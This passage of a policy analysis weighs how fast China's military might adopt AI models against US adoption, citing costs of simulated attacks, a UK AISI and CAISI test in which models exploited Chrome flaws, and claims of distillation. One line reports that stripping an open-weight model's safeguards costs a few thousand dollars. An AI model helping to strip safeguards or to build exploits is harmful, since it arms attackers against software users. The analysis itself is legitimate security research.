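Analysts such as Remler and BISI can concede that China's models are behind and still see an advantage for the PLA, because an older model that units use every day may do more for an army than a better one whose developer is fighting the defence ministry in court. A PLA unit can also change an open-weight model as it likes, and the House committee estimates that stripping out GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars.

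The Chinese models are also cheaper to use. In UK AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an army might accept that if it could run seventy attempts for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Probasco and colleagues' warning about adoption supports the same conclusion.

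These are good reasons to expect fast adoption, but they don't measure it. Most of the evidence on the PLA is requests and contracts, whereas GenAI.mil has a record of wide, though often light, use. Kania and Laskai's doubts about the state groups' dominance also still apply, and the purges add to them.

The sceptics' case is strongest for work where a few months make a large difference. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 and the leading American models 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The best American models ran their own code on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. By the end of the year, a later Kimi model had caught up with some American models from June, but defenders had had several months to use the stronger models to find and fix flaws.

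Mahmood (2026) argues in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that a consistent lag of a few months is what one would expect if Chinese labs were copying American models through distillation rather than innovating independently. The lag has been less steady than he implies, since Epoch AI's figures range from four to 14 months, and chip shortages could also keep Chinese labs a similar distance behind. But if he is right, Chinese labs have to wait for American models to copy, so better access to Chinese models cannot take the PLA past the American frontier.

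The disagreement arises partly because each side has a different kind of work in mind. A seven-month-old model is good enough for translating news or drafting a supply order, so the army that uses it more widely will probably benefit more. A cyber unit looking for undiscovered flaws may need the newest model, and adopting an older one quickly is a poor substitute.
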